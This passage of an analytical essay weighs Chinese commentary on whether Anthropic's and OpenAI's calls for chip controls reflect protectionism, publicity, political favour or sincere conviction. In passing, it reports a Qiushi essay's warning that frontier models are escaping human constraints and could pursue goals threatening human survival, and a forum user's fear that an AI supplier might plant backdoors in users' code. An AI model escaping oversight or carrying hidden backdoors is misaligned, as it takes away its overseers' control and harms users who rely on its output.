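Amodei's article only partly fits the essayist's description of him. Amodei called V3 "the real innovation" and DeepSeek's advances "genuine and impressive". He singled out its handling of the key-value cache, a store of earlier results that a model reuses as it generates text, and its use of "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The essayist admits that Amodei called V3 innovative, but makes the praise sound grudging.

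The essayist also misstates Amodei's argument about cost. Amodei accepted the $6 million training cost for V3 at face value in a footnote, while noting that outsiders could not check all of it, and used the report of 50,000 chips only to estimate DeepSeek's total spending. The essayist says he used the chip report to show that V3 must have cost more than $6 million to train, and this misreading also supports the charge that he contradicted himself about smuggling. The essayist also says Amodei attributed DeepSeek's low costs to its having built on American research, but he did not write that, and he took no position on distillation.

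The essayist has a better case on R1. Amodei wrote that it "essentially replicates" o1 and did not discuss whether learning without human ratings was an advance. The essayist points out that OpenAI had credited DeepSeek with finding its reasoning methods independently. This does not refute Amodei, since DeepSeek could have found them independently and still come second, but he could have been more generous. He also promoted Claude in an article about national security, writing that it was extremely good at coding and at talking with people, and that on such tasks "there's just no comparison with DeepSeek".

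The timing of Anthropic's calls for controls is a bigger problem for the essay's argument. The essayist concedes that Amodei had asked for tighter controls before and had "always been like this", so R1 can explain only why he returned to the subject so soon and at such length. Anthropic released a model that could reason step by step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in late February 2025, but it still sent the White House its chip proposals in March and followed them with a longer paper on 30 April. If Amodei had only been covering for the lack of such a model, he could have dropped the subject after the February release.

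The two English versions differ about what Anthropic would do next. In Coinlive's version, Anthropic would probably keep using human feedback, supplemented by other kinds of reinforcement learning. In GenAI Assembling's, Anthropic's next model would probably have notable reinforcement learning abilities, and the writer mentions that the company had hired Julian Schrittwieser, a leading researcher in the field, from DeepMind. The second forecast is closer to what Amodei had written. He counted Anthropic among the companies that had found the new training very effective and said companies were rushing to spend far more on it, so he was not defending an old method against DeepSeek's new one.

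Amodei and the essayist disagree about chips. The essayist thought DeepSeek had shown that good engineering can replace computing power, and that Amodei would not believe it because his company's approach depended on computing power. Amodei expected American companies to adopt the same engineering and still spend billions. If the essayist is right, chip controls would do little to protect Anthropic, because DeepSeek could manage without the chips. The controls protect Anthropic only if building the best models depends on chips, which would also strengthen Amodei's security argument. His business interest and his stated reasons depend on the same belief about chips, so the fact that he would profit from the controls can't show which of them motivated him.

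### The model as the only moat

A second Chinese commentary, DataFunTalk's *Anthropic's Report on Lobsters, Pregnant Women, and Banned Chips*, answered Anthropic's paper of 30 April 2025, which had described smugglers hiding chips in a false pregnancy bump and packing them with live lobsters. The commentary followed the paper's links to both stories. The lobster story dated from 2023 and involved Nvidia Quadro K2200 graphics cards, a 2014 model that nobody would want for training AI. The pregnancy story dated from 2022 and involved ordinary computer processors. The writer asked how many pregnant women and lobsters it would take to build a training cluster.

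The joke is fair because, although both stories show that people smuggle electronics into China, neither shows anyone smuggling AI chips, let alone in the quantities a large training run needs. DataFunTalk's writer did not try to refute the rest of the paper, which argued that Huawei's best chip did about half as much work per watt as Nvidia's and that Chinese factories could not make enough good chips. The writer wanted to know why Anthropic, of all companies, kept producing such reports.

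The writer argued that Anthropic was protecting its moat, the business term for whatever keeps rivals from taking a company's customers. Google, OpenAI and Meta had more to fall back on, the writer said, while Anthropic's model was its only product and its only moat. The paper mentioned DeepSeek 23 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still strong at coding, but Anthropic would be most vulnerable if DeepSeek overtook it there.

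This argument holds up better than the one about R1 because it does not depend on what Anthropic had released in a particular month. A company with one product has good reason to worry about every competitor that might match it. But DataFunTalk also noted that Google's updated Gemini 2.5 Pro had just passed Claude 3.7 in coding on a public ranking. The competitor that had caught up was therefore American, and no chip control aimed at China would slow it down. DataFunTalk also claimed that other big American AI companies had not behaved like Anthropic and were just competing on products, but OpenAI had asked for global bans on Huawei chips less than two months earlier.

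By 2026 state media were arguing from price more openly. On 14 May that year Anthropic published *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, which urged Washington to tighten chip controls, punish distillation and promote American AI abroad. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) argued that each proposal served Anthropic's business. It said that describing Chinese AI as dependent on American chips and models made Anthropic look superior, that restrictions would weaken its rivals, and that government promotion would bring it customers overseas. The reporters cited an analysis by Morph, an American company, in which producing 50 million tokens (the units of text developers pay for) cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with comparable OpenAI ones, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. They suggested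 that Anthropic cut its prices instead of hiring geopolitical analysts, one of whom it had offered up to $295,000 a year.

This comes closest of the Chinese texts on the subject to a complete commercial case, since it names who would gain from each proposal and how. It also gives figures for the price gap, which the essay of early 2025 had only asserted. But it gives no evidence that the price gap prompted the paper, and a company convinced that China's AI was a military danger would also hire analysts and write policy papers. The "anxiety" in the headline needs qualifying too. Three months later Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a Chinese state media account, wrote that Claude models held the top three places on leading rankings and that 39% of the world's developers used Anthropic's coding tool between May and July. Anthropic had a great deal to lose, but customers were not yet leaving it over price.

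### Publicity

On 5 September 2025, the day after Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled customers, the telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told the Global Times that the move was "commercial hype". The newspaper used the phrase in its headline, *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用* ("Commercial hype! A US AI model threatens to ban Chinese companies from using it") (Li, 2025). Xiang said Anthropic was stirring up public opinion because it could not overwhelm its competitors. AI depends on storage, communications and smart devices as well as on chips, algorithms, models and data, he said, and Anthropic was strong in only some of these. He added that the company flattered itself if it thought Chinese companies relied on it, and that the rule would have no practical effect.

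If Xiang is right that the rule would have no effect, it could not have protected Anthropic from Chinese competition. Anyone who attributes both motives to Anthropic has to say that the company misjudged its own importance, or that it wanted protection and settled for attention. Xiang's argument about breadth of technology is also weaker than it sounds, because a company's coding model can be useful to programmers at ByteDance even if the company doesn't make phones or run networks.

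The best evidence against him is the revenue Anthropic expected to lose, which the same article reports. Hundreds of millions of dollars is a lot to give up for publicity, and if the estimate was right, Chinese-owned companies were buying a good deal of Claude. Li also reported that investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion in its latest funding round. A company worth that much might still give up some sales to convince investors and American customers that it is indispensable and trustworthy. But investors set that valuation before the announcement, so publicity could only have helped with a later round.

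A year later, Anthropic was preparing a much larger sale to investors, a public listing of its shares. In August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the company was peddling a grand story to investors, with a potential market of more than $30 trillion. But that story was about AI remaking the world's productivity. Linking it to chip controls would require evidence that warnings about China raised the value of the shares, and investors could just as easily take those warnings as a reminder of cheap Chinese competition.

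### Favour in Washington

The second half of the early essay, which only Coinlive carried, gives Amodei another motive. The essayist wrote that Anthropic sells safety, which appeals to companies, but that the customer it most wants is the US government. It was not doing well there. In January 2025 the White House had announced Stargate, a huge data-centre project with OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank as main participants and no role for Anthropic. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who supports Trump, attacked Amodei's article as political manipulation by a closed company. The essayist argued that Amodei wanted to join the circle that made AI policy and needed a more radical position on China to do so. Chip controls were also a demand that the White House could easily understand.

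Unlike fear of DeepSeek, this reading explains the *Wall Street Journal* article of 6 January, which came out before R1 and had Trump's name in its title. It also explains why Amodei chose chips, which officials control, over lower prices or a better model. But the essayist's other examples weaken it. Amodei had called Stargate "a mess" at Davos, and he had backed a California AI safety bill that most of Silicon Valley opposed and the governor refused to sign. The essayist counted these among the contradictory things Amodei did to win government work, but a man seeking contracts from Trump would not mock the president's new project in public.

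In June 2026 Zhou Tian Finance made a broader version of this argument on the technology site 36Kr. It said that the "China threat" earned Anthropic credit with the American security establishment, and called the quarrel a contest over who defines legitimacy. Defining legitimacy would be worth more than any single contract. If officials and large companies come to treat Anthropic's standards as the test of a trustworthy model, its rivals have to meet a test written around its strengths, and a Chinese company may fail it on ownership alone. In an earlier passage quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, Weijin Research, an independent Chinese analysis firm, argued that putting safety first was both a moral stance and a commercial moat, and that it worked especially well with companies and governments.

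These arguments can hold even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. A safety record can attract customers because the company takes safety seriously. The claim about legitimacy also requires showing that Anthropic shaped its warnings about China to suit the people who would grant it that legitimacy.

The most specific attempt to show a commercial motive concerns 23 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Anthropic to the Pentagon and demanded that it remove Claude's limits on military use. The same day, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, 36Kr called the accusation a lobbying document timed for the talks, meant to use the Chinese threat to win a contract dispute. The timing is striking, but 36Kr would need to show that Anthropic knew of the summons when it chose the date.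 If Anthropic did intend this, it failed. Within days Trump barred the company from federal contracts, and it could have avoided the dispute by giving the Pentagon what it asked for.

Xinzhi Observatory, a column on the Chinese nationalist news site Guancha, drew the opposite conclusion from that week. It argued that Amodei took a hard line against Chinese companies and also refused the Pentagon because he worried about powerful AI spreading without limits, whoever held it. The columnist granted that Anthropic had helped the American campaign against Chinese technology, but did not think hostility to China was the company's original motive.

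Other Chinese writers argued that the companies both feared rivals and wanted political help against them. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly sharing information to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, through a forum that Fudan University noted they had founded for safety research. Feng Haoqin, a researcher at a Chinese technology think tank, told Ni (2026), in *遏制中企?美国AI三巨头罕见合作* ("Containing Chinese companies? A rare partnership among three US AI giants"), that worry about competition was the main reason. At a deeper level, he said, the companies might be playing up "security risks" so that Washington would hold back Chinese rivals for them. This explains why firms that compete for customers would cooperate. It also avoids a weakness of the essay of early 2025, because it does not depend on which company lacks a reasoning model or charges the most.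 All three lose if a cheap copy takes their customers. Bloomberg had reported that they were worried about this and about safety risks from the copies, and Feng did not say how he knew that safety came second.

### Why OpenAI drew less comment

OpenAI's submission of March 2025 went further than anything Anthropic proposed that year, but direct Chinese reactions to it are scarce. CGTN's *OpenAI targets China's DeepSeek in letter to U.S. government* (2025) is a short, largely neutral news item. It attributed the accusations to Lehane, with verbs such as "claimed" and "alleged", and quoted nobody in reply. It did not mention the proposed ban on Huawei chips or the "commercial growth lens", which were the easiest parts to attack. The Internet Governance Project, an American group, was more critical. It called the submission neo-mercantilism, the use of state power to win trade, and complained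 that the argument was growing tiresome after Huawei and TikTok. Ambassador Fu had made the same comparison in February.

OpenAI's proposals went almost unnoticed, perhaps partly because they took up two lines of a long document about many other things. Amodei, by contrast, had published an article about DeepSeek under his own name at the height of the excitement over it, and Anthropic's later rule cut off Chinese-owned customers.

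Chinese commentators questioned OpenAI's motives more directly in the summer, after it published a blog post about Zhipu, a Beijing AI company little known abroad. Bi Qi told Yang and Ren that the post listed none of Zhipu's technical strengths and dwelt on its funding and foreign offices. He concluded that OpenAI was exaggerating Zhipu's success, especially in raising money from the Chinese state, to lobby Washington for favourable policies or even direct funding. He added that American AI companies wanted such hype to secure their own supply of capital. An unnamed observer also thought OpenAI was trying to get the government's attention. As a counterpoint, the reporters cited the American investor Bill Gurley, who found it very odd for a company to make its competitor famous. That is a fair objection to a purely commercial explanation, unless OpenAI cared more about reaching officials than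 customers.

One industry insider told the two reporters that Chinese AI circles had paid the post little attention because an OpenAI blog did not carry much authority. Early in 2026, NetEase's *OpenAI 内部报告* ("OpenAI internal report") summarised a review by OpenAI's intelligence analysts of the year since R1. They had found that the US still led in capability, that China had gained in price and deployment, and that computing power was China's real bottleneck. The article called part of the review "quite interesting" and did not accuse OpenAI of anything.

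### What each motive would predict

Companies that sincerely feared Chinese AI would behave much like companies protecting their market, so the useful predictions are those that differ between the two motives.

A company defending its prices would target the products that undercut it. It would want to keep Chinese open-weight models out of American and allied markets, because chip controls don't affect weights that customers have already downloaded. It would dislike cheap American open models nearly as much, and it would sound more alarmed whenever a rival caught up. OpenAI's proposal to exclude some Chinese models from allied data centres fits this pattern better than Anthropic's requests do. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei said in July 2026 that such a ban would shield companies like his from competition but had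 never been his goal. A more patient company might prefer to slow down the next generation of Chinese models, and it would ask for chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic asks for both, but someone worried only about security might well do the same.

If the motive were publicity, the pattern should be different, with announcements clustered around funding rounds, product launches and share sales. Anthropic would favour dramatic, cheap gestures and lose interest in enforcing them once press coverage faded. It would have little reason to spend time on licence thresholds for middle-tier countries, a subject it raised in both March and April 2025. The ownership rule was dramatic but not cheap. Ant and ByteDance staff were still getting access to Claude in 2026, which fits a publicity motive, but Anthropic's updated policy that November suggests that it had not lost interest in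 enforcement.

If Anthropic's main aim was favour in Washington, its position should have moved with the government's. It should have gone quiet on chip controls when the Trump administration allowed sales of the H20 and later the H200, and it should have given way to the Pentagon. It did neither, and it gained little favour. Axios published *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) in March, and by July its *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described strained relations with policymakers, developers and partners. Someone who still believes in this motive would have to argue that Anthropic was bypassing the president to court the security establishment, or waiting for a different president.

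## Engineers and researchers: politics, conviction and the standing of AI safety

Chinese engineers and researchers who objected to the American companies often blamed politics more than money. Some thought the companies had taken their government's side against China. Others thought Amodei believed everything he wrote, which did not reassure them. The dispute also threatened the standing of AI safety in China, because the company best known for the cause was calling China an adversary.

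### Taking sides

After Amodei's article of 29 January 2025, Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reported conversations from several groups on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, where AI engineers, product managers and investors discuss their work. According to the piece, many of them thought Amodei's view "isn't entirely wrong" but that he had conveniently left out important facts, and they found his article small-minded.

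The author did not list the missing facts. One may be in a rebuttal by a Chinese engineer, widely shared at the time, which mainly argued that AI will spread regardless of what the US forbids. The engineer complained that Amodei had not fully acknowledged that DeepSeek could have reached its results without any data from OpenAI, but Amodei had not accused DeepSeek of using such data. The two held similar views of the technology but disagreed about what governments could do about it. The engineer called DeepSeek's progress a predictable step along a known path, made by excellent engineering and without new mathematics, which is nearly what Amodei had written.

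Another engineer in the groups wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Amodei were all calling for restrictions on Chinese AI, so this was now about politics and "picking sides". The idealistic pursuit of better AI, the engineer added, was "long gone". If rival companies with different businesses make the same demand, politics is a better explanation than any one company's worry about its prices. But the engineer quoted none of the four men, and OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, soon sent the White House quite different proposals.

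A third member answered Amodei with a proverb: "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." This is a good answer to a company that wants to win customers by holding back a competitor, but it works less well against Amodei's argument about the balance of military power, where a rival's weakness does count as one's own strength. It depends on the assumption that AI is mainly a source of shared benefit, and Amodei feared that it would not stay one.

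These remarks all come from anonymous messages selected by one person, so they don't show how common each view was. They are still useful because the writers were talking to colleagues and had no need to please newspaper readers.

Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) made the political argument more formally in the center's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). In an essay of 11 June 2026, Amodei had called for compulsory testing of powerful models and for a coalition of democracies with tighter chip controls. Yao and Guo thought he was trying to repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration by fitting the company's idea of safety to American interests. Their best evidence was his proposal to ban the "domestic use" of fully autonomous weapons. They argued that the ban would apply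 everywhere if the aim were the safety of humanity.

By the scholars' own summary, though, Amodei's proposal comes in a part of the essay about the danger to civil liberties when a government turns such weapons on its own citizens, which explains the word "domestic". The scholars are right that his ban would leave the US free to use these weapons abroad, and a Chinese reader has good reason to notice. The proposal did little to please Washington. The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its two strongest models, and the company had to disable the models for everyone.

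### "Adversarial nations"

When Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025, it referred to companies from restricted regions, "including adversarial nations like China". The wording mattered as much as the rule to some Chinese readers. A technology writer on 网易新闻 (NetEase News) called the announcement another escalation of the AI confrontation between the US and China, and listed the ownership test and this phrase as its two main points. The writer also acknowledged that Claude was outstanding at programming and that many Chinese projects used it, openly or not.

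Developers discussed the phrase the next day on V2EX, a Chinese forum, in a short thread titled *大家怎么看待 A 社最新发文* ("What does everyone think of Anthropic's latest post?") (qrcoderlwq, 2025). One was astonished that Anthropic had labelled China a hostile country. Another replied that the label was the US government's. A third wrote only that the rule was "a good thing". The longest replies came from a user called Neoth, who feared that a company that regards its users as enemies might feel free to steal their secrets, secretly give them worse answers or plant backdoors in their code. Neoth thought American law would not stop it.

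Neoth offered no evidence that Anthropic had done or planned any of this. But OpenAI made much the same argument about DeepSeek, that a supplier on the other side of a political conflict could tamper with its product without the customer ever knowing. The thread had only seven replies, so it is not a measure of opinion among Chinese developers.

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on the research that led to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resigned on 19 September 2025, two weeks after the announcement. He started at Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to his strong disagreement with "the anti-china statements Anthropic has made", especially the recent one that called China an "adversarial nation". He said the other 60% was more complicated and that he could not explain it because most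 of it involved internal information.

Yao objected to what Anthropic had said about China, though by his own estimate this accounted for less than half of his decision to leave. He did not discuss the company's motives, including whether it was protecting its market. He wrote that he believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with the statement, but "I don't think there is a way for me to stay". If he was right about his colleagues, the wording reflected the leadership's views more than the staff's, though he cited no count. He still recommended Anthropic as one of the best places for physicists to begin in AI, and he left for another American-owned company.

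### Amodei's answer to the charge of hypocrisy

In February 2025, seven months before Yao resigned, Amodei had tried to prevent this kind of offence. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, asked him what he would say to Chinese students in the West who wondered why they should work for him. Amodei replied, much as he had written in January, that he objected to authoritarian government, not to researchers. He added that his view would be completely different if China had taken a more liberal path. "This is not about animus against a country," he said. The September announcement dropped this distinction by applying the word "adversarial" to the nation.

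Schneider also raised the harder objection that Amodei, who had described in his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty around the world, now wanted to keep advanced chips from a country with a sixth of the world's people. The Chinese essay that GenAI Assembling translated begins with the same contrast, which its author found "jarring", with "a hint of hypocrisy".

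Amodei replied that the two essays came from "a single worldview", and that the first had already called for locking down the supply chain. He argued that a government that holds a powerful model can use it for anything, including weapons, while a customer who rents it through a programming interface can do only what the model's owner allows. An American company could therefore sell China help with cancer drugs or energy production and refuse requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. He said that "the plan isn't just like, crush our adversaries", and that in the long run everyone should have all the uses of AI under some form of international governance. He thought the US could lead by two years at most, and he hoped it would use that time to negotiate from strength.

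This answer is coherent, but it would leave China dependent on American companies for one of the most valuable technologies in the world. In the same interview, Amodei said he worried less about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in American data centres, because the US could withdraw access instantly. That power would alarm any government whose companies relied on the access.

Anthropic has also moved away from the plan in practice. Under the ownership rule, a Chinese-owned drug developer in Singapore could no longer rent Claude for the research Amodei had used as an example. The plan relied on blocking dangerous requests one by one, but the company's reasons for the rule imply that this is not enough. Amodei could say that he was describing a later stage, with stronger models and some agreement in place, but until then Chinese readers have only his word that the benefits will arrive.

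Schneider joked that the interview would not go viral in China, but ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* reports that several WeChat accounts translated it in full. One version that included the passage about China's political path disappeared from the app, while others stayed up. Few commentators discussed the plan to share benefits. One account, whose name means "Ten Years of Venture Capital", complained of an astonishing double standard. In its summary, Amodei thought that DeepSeek was unsafe and that China's best researchers had no future at home, so they might as well come to America. Amodei had told Schneider that he hoped, first of all, that DeepSeek's engineers would come and work in the US, for Anthropic or another company. He probably meant it as a compliment, but to readers who already saw a campaign to hold China back, it sounded like an attempt to take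 its talent as well.

### Sincere, and no more reassuring

By 2026, several Chinese writers had concluded that Amodei meant what he said, and much of their evidence came from American reporting. In August, Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) ("The bizarre other side of Anthropic's founder") introduced a translation of a profile from the American outlet The Information. In the profile, one investor called Amodei more like a religious leader than a chief executive. When a board member proposed a campaign to advertise AI's promise in fields like drug discovery, Amodei refused because he considered AI closer to a question of human survival. The profile also reported that he had once declined to visit China for fear of being kidnapped. Z Finance's own introduction described a man on a historic mission who would ignore investors, governments and short-term profit when they conflicted with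 his judgement about AI safety.

Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a summary and translation of another interview, gave a similar impression in June. It noted that Amodei had kept supporting chip controls even though large technology companies were among his investors. An editor's note warned that his remarks had never been very friendly to "the great Eastern country" and that readers should judge for themselves.

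Some writers who believed Amodei was sincere, rather than using fear to sell a product, still criticized him. *Anthropic 万字 AI 治理长文* (2026), published by the technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), described him as an executive with a strong sense of responsibility who was, in effect, trying to bring about an unprecedented transfer of power. It added that Silicon Valley's elite was rewriting the rules of human society. On this view, his motives hardly matter, because if a few companies' ideas of danger become law, those companies will have gained power over everyone else.

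*Anthropic最大的风险，是阿莫代伊“德不配位”* (2026), written under the pen name 元变量 ("Meta Variable"), took the argument further in November. The title uses an old phrase for someone whose virtue falls short of his position. The writer treated Amodei's convictions with some sympathy and traced them to illness. Amodei's father died in 2006 after years of hepatitis C, not long before a drug appeared that would probably have cured him. Amodei had cancer in 2014. The writer said he turned to AI to speed up medicine and came to fear that it could behave like a tumour, pursuing its goal without malice and destroying its host.

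The writer also explained why a sincere man would lobby in Washington. If only Anthropic slows down, its competitors and other countries carry on, so its caution achieves nothing unless it can influence them too. But the writer argued that each of Amodei's demands now also served Anthropic's competitive position and his own wealth and power, and concluded that Amodei's judgement had become a more pressing problem than the safety of the models. This is a stronger objection than calling him a hypocrite, because when his beliefs and interests favour the same policies, neither he nor anyone else can easily tell which he is acting on. He also has fewer occasions to find out that he is wrong.

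State media portrayed conviction as more sinister. In August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) ("Anthropic has caught the American disease") argued that a saviour complex had made the company, in people's eyes, a symbol of overreach and surveillance. To a company that believes it is saving humanity, the article reasoned, collecting a little user data or skipping a little consent seems minor. As evidence it cited Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which had an option to skip permission requests and, from 14 August, a default mode in which the software itself judged which actions were risky.

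These settings are poor evidence of anyone's philosophy. The option has "dangerously" in its name and users must switch it on themselves, and a company could offer both simply because programmers tire of approving every step. Yuyuan Tantian makes a better point when it asks who decides what counts as safe for the most advanced models. A person certain of his mission is likely to think he should decide, and China would have no part in the decision.

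Anthropic's certainty has drawn similar criticism outside China. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, compared the company's policy papers to religious doctrine. He complained that they offered only two futures, one led by democracies and one by authoritarian governments, and that the company showed no willingness to consider contrary evidence. Ding criticised the reasoning and mostly did not question Amodei's good faith. A believer who thinks civilisation is at stake has much less reason to compromise than a cynic who wants a larger market and may settle for part of it. But a person can hold a belief too firmly and still be right, so none of these arguments shows that Amodei's fears about China or AI are mistaken.

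### One word for safety and security

English-speaking specialists usually separate AI safety from security. Safety means preventing harm from the systems themselves, through accidents, misuse or models pursuing goals their makers never intended. Security means protection from adversaries such as spies, thieves and hostile armies. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全). "AI safety" and "AI security" are both *rengong zhineng anquan*, and national security is *guojia anquan*. Writers can add words to make the difference clear, but a reader told that a company devoted to *anquan* wants to withhold chips for the sake of *anquan* will easily take its safety mission and its national security case for a single argument.

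The common accusation that Anthropic presents protectionism as safety therefore combines two claims, that Anthropic exaggerates what AI systems might do by themselves and that it exaggerates what the Chinese state might do with them. Each needs its own evidence. Proof that Beijing has no hold over DeepSeek's engineers, for example, would not show that the risk of runaway AI is exaggerated.

In 2025, the American companies mostly based their arguments on what the Chinese state might do. Amodei did so in his January article, OpenAI in its submission and Anthropic in its ownership rule. The clearest exception was Anthropic's warning about R1 and biological weapons, which concerned safety in the ordinary sense.

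In the ChinaTalk interview, however, Amodei did connect the two. He argued that if the US and China are level, neither can risk stopping to make its systems safe. Any American law that slowed development would meet the objection that China would jump ahead, which he called "absolutely correct". If the US were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that lead on safety and still be in front. Chip controls build a lead by holding China back rather than by speeding up American development, which would leave less time for caution. He admitted that the approach might be futile.

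An investment blogger on WeChat, in a passage ChinaTalk translated, summed this up as the view that containing China is "more critical than AI safety itself", and thought it subtly made China responsible for the danger. This is too harsh on Amodei's reasoning, because he wanted the lead partly as a means to safety. But it is partly fair, because he also wanted the lead for its own sake, since he did not expect China's government to use powerful AI well. The plan also does not require American companies to use their extra months for safety rather than for competing with each other.

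Ding also doubted the link between a lead in AI and safety. He cited a formal study of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team knows its own progress but not that of the others. In that study, adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capability is low, but less dangerous when it is higher. He also warned that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if chips could one day help verify that countries were keeping an agreement. He accepted that the controls might be justified despite this harm, but thought Anthropic should acknowledge it.

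By 2026 Amodei's writing had brought safety and security, both *anquan* in Chinese, closer together. His June essay set out one programme that covered both loss of control of AI systems and tighter chip controls. In September he called for a worldwide slowdown while asking the US to keep restricting chips. These texts give more support than those of 2025 to critics who say that safety is being used against China.

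### Whether the distrust reached the warnings

The reaction to Amodei's September essay is the clearest case of a safety warning being taken as further proof of hostility because of who gave it. The essay warned of a danger to everyone, including China, and called for a slowdown to keep AI under human control. The day after he published it, Beijing Daily ran an article whose headline accused America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI. The article said the call for a slowdown exposed what he had been disguising.

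Other Chinese readers separated the case for AI safety from the motives of the people making it. One of the WeChat accounts that attacked the ChinaTalk interview began by conceding that AI safety matters and that "no one would deny that". It objected to people who use safety as a shield for technological hegemony. When Amodei called for binding regulation in June 2026, *Anthropic 万字长文* (新浪网, 2026), written by a Chinese venture-capital account and carried by the web portal Sina, welcomed the call as a landmark in AI governance rather than an ordinary industry statement. That same month, the Fudan centre whose scholars found commercial and political interests behind his essay published a long report on the dangers of superintelligence, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026).

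The state news agency, Xinhua, also published concerns about AI safety alongside criticism of technology restrictions. In *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* ("The world urgently needs to improve AI governance"), Zhang (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could find many unknown flaws in widely used software and build attacks on them, and that this had worried bankers and technologists. The article treated Anthropic's account of the model's dangers as fact. Zhang also cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning that humans must make sure AI does not turn on them. The same article accused a few rich countries of building technical barriers to preserve a monopoly, a criticism of the kind of policy Anthropic supports.

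Chinese scholars who work on AI governance have mostly continued to treat AI's risks as a reason to cooperate. Jia and Wang (2026), in *Governing AI before it governs us*, proposed that countries start with technical safety standards, which they called the lowest common denominator among states regardless of political differences. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, discussed the risks of AI and China's responsibility for managing them in a People's Daily interview translated by Pekingnology (2026). Another Tsinghua centre, CISS (2026), reports 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. Amodei had told Schneider that cooperation with China, if possible at all, would probably come through this sort of contact between researchers.

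Some of this concern predates the quarrel. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, refers to an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons that Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024. It also quotes a Chinese call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". Chinese officials did not need Anthropic to persuade them of the risks, which may help explain why they remained concerned after losing faith in the company.

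The strongest statement came in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) lists dangers that cross borders, including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could turn a misjudgement into a war. The essay describes as more alarming the signs that frontier models are already escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and even threaten human survival. These warnings closely resemble Amodei's, though the vocabulary differs.

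Qing Yuan went on to blame "individual countries" for the pan-securitization of AI and repeated rounds of export controls. The remedies proposed near the end use *anquan* in both senses. The author argues that countries should hold a firm line on *anquan* (safety) so that AI always stays under human control, and should together oppose any country that puts its own *anquan* (national security) above that of others. The author can without contradiction accept the danger that Western safety researchers describe and reject the American policy of restricting chips.

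Eleven days later the journal's website, 求是网, published a digest titled *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What real challenges does global AI governance face?"). It kept the passage warning about human survival but left out the complaint about export controls, so the warning was evidently more than a way to introduce the complaint.

An official essay shows what the Party is willing to have its members read, but it is weaker evidence of what engineers privately think. Beijing also has its own reason to discuss AI risk, because talk of shared danger supports its case for a larger role in writing global rules. Still, the Party would hardly have printed such a passage in its leading journal if it had come to see AI risk as an American pretext.

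The damage is more apparent in the two countries' ability to cooperate. Qing Yuan wrote that export controls and exclusive clubs had eroded trust between the major powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment. The essay therefore recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not list loss of control, which it had just called more alarming than the rest.

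## Who gains from the restrictions, and who steers whom

The public evidence supports the charge of protectionism much more strongly against OpenAI in 2025 than against Anthropic, and it counts against the idea that either company controls American policy. That evidence shows who stood to gain from the companies' proposals, what the companies gave up and how often the US government did as they asked. Outsiders cannot check what the companies' executives privately believed.

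### OpenAI's requests and their Western critics

OpenAI's March 2025 submission included its proposed bans alongside requests about state AI laws and copyright. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, noted that the company cited China in support of one request after another, even when it urged the government to use more AI, which would supposedly set an example to counter Beijing's. OpenAI also wanted companies that joined a voluntary federal scheme to get an easier path to government contracts, including national security work.

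A threat from China could justify keeping a Chinese model out of a power station, but it has much less to do with whether OpenAI should pay novelists. When a company uses the same argument to ask for so many favours, a reader may fairly suspect that it chose the argument to sway officials.

Some of the harshest criticism came from Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project, which thought OpenAI wanted to become a "national champion", a company that the state promotes and protects. The group pointed out that OpenAI had defined democratic AI as including fair competition and developers' freedom to choose their tools, but was now asking the government to keep Chinese tools away from them. It also accused OpenAI of confusing DeepSeek's downloadable model with the app that runs from China, and warned that the same reasoning could be applied to home routers, laptops and cars. This criticism resembles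 Beijing's complaint about overstretching the concept of national security, but these scholars have no evident stake in DeepSeek.

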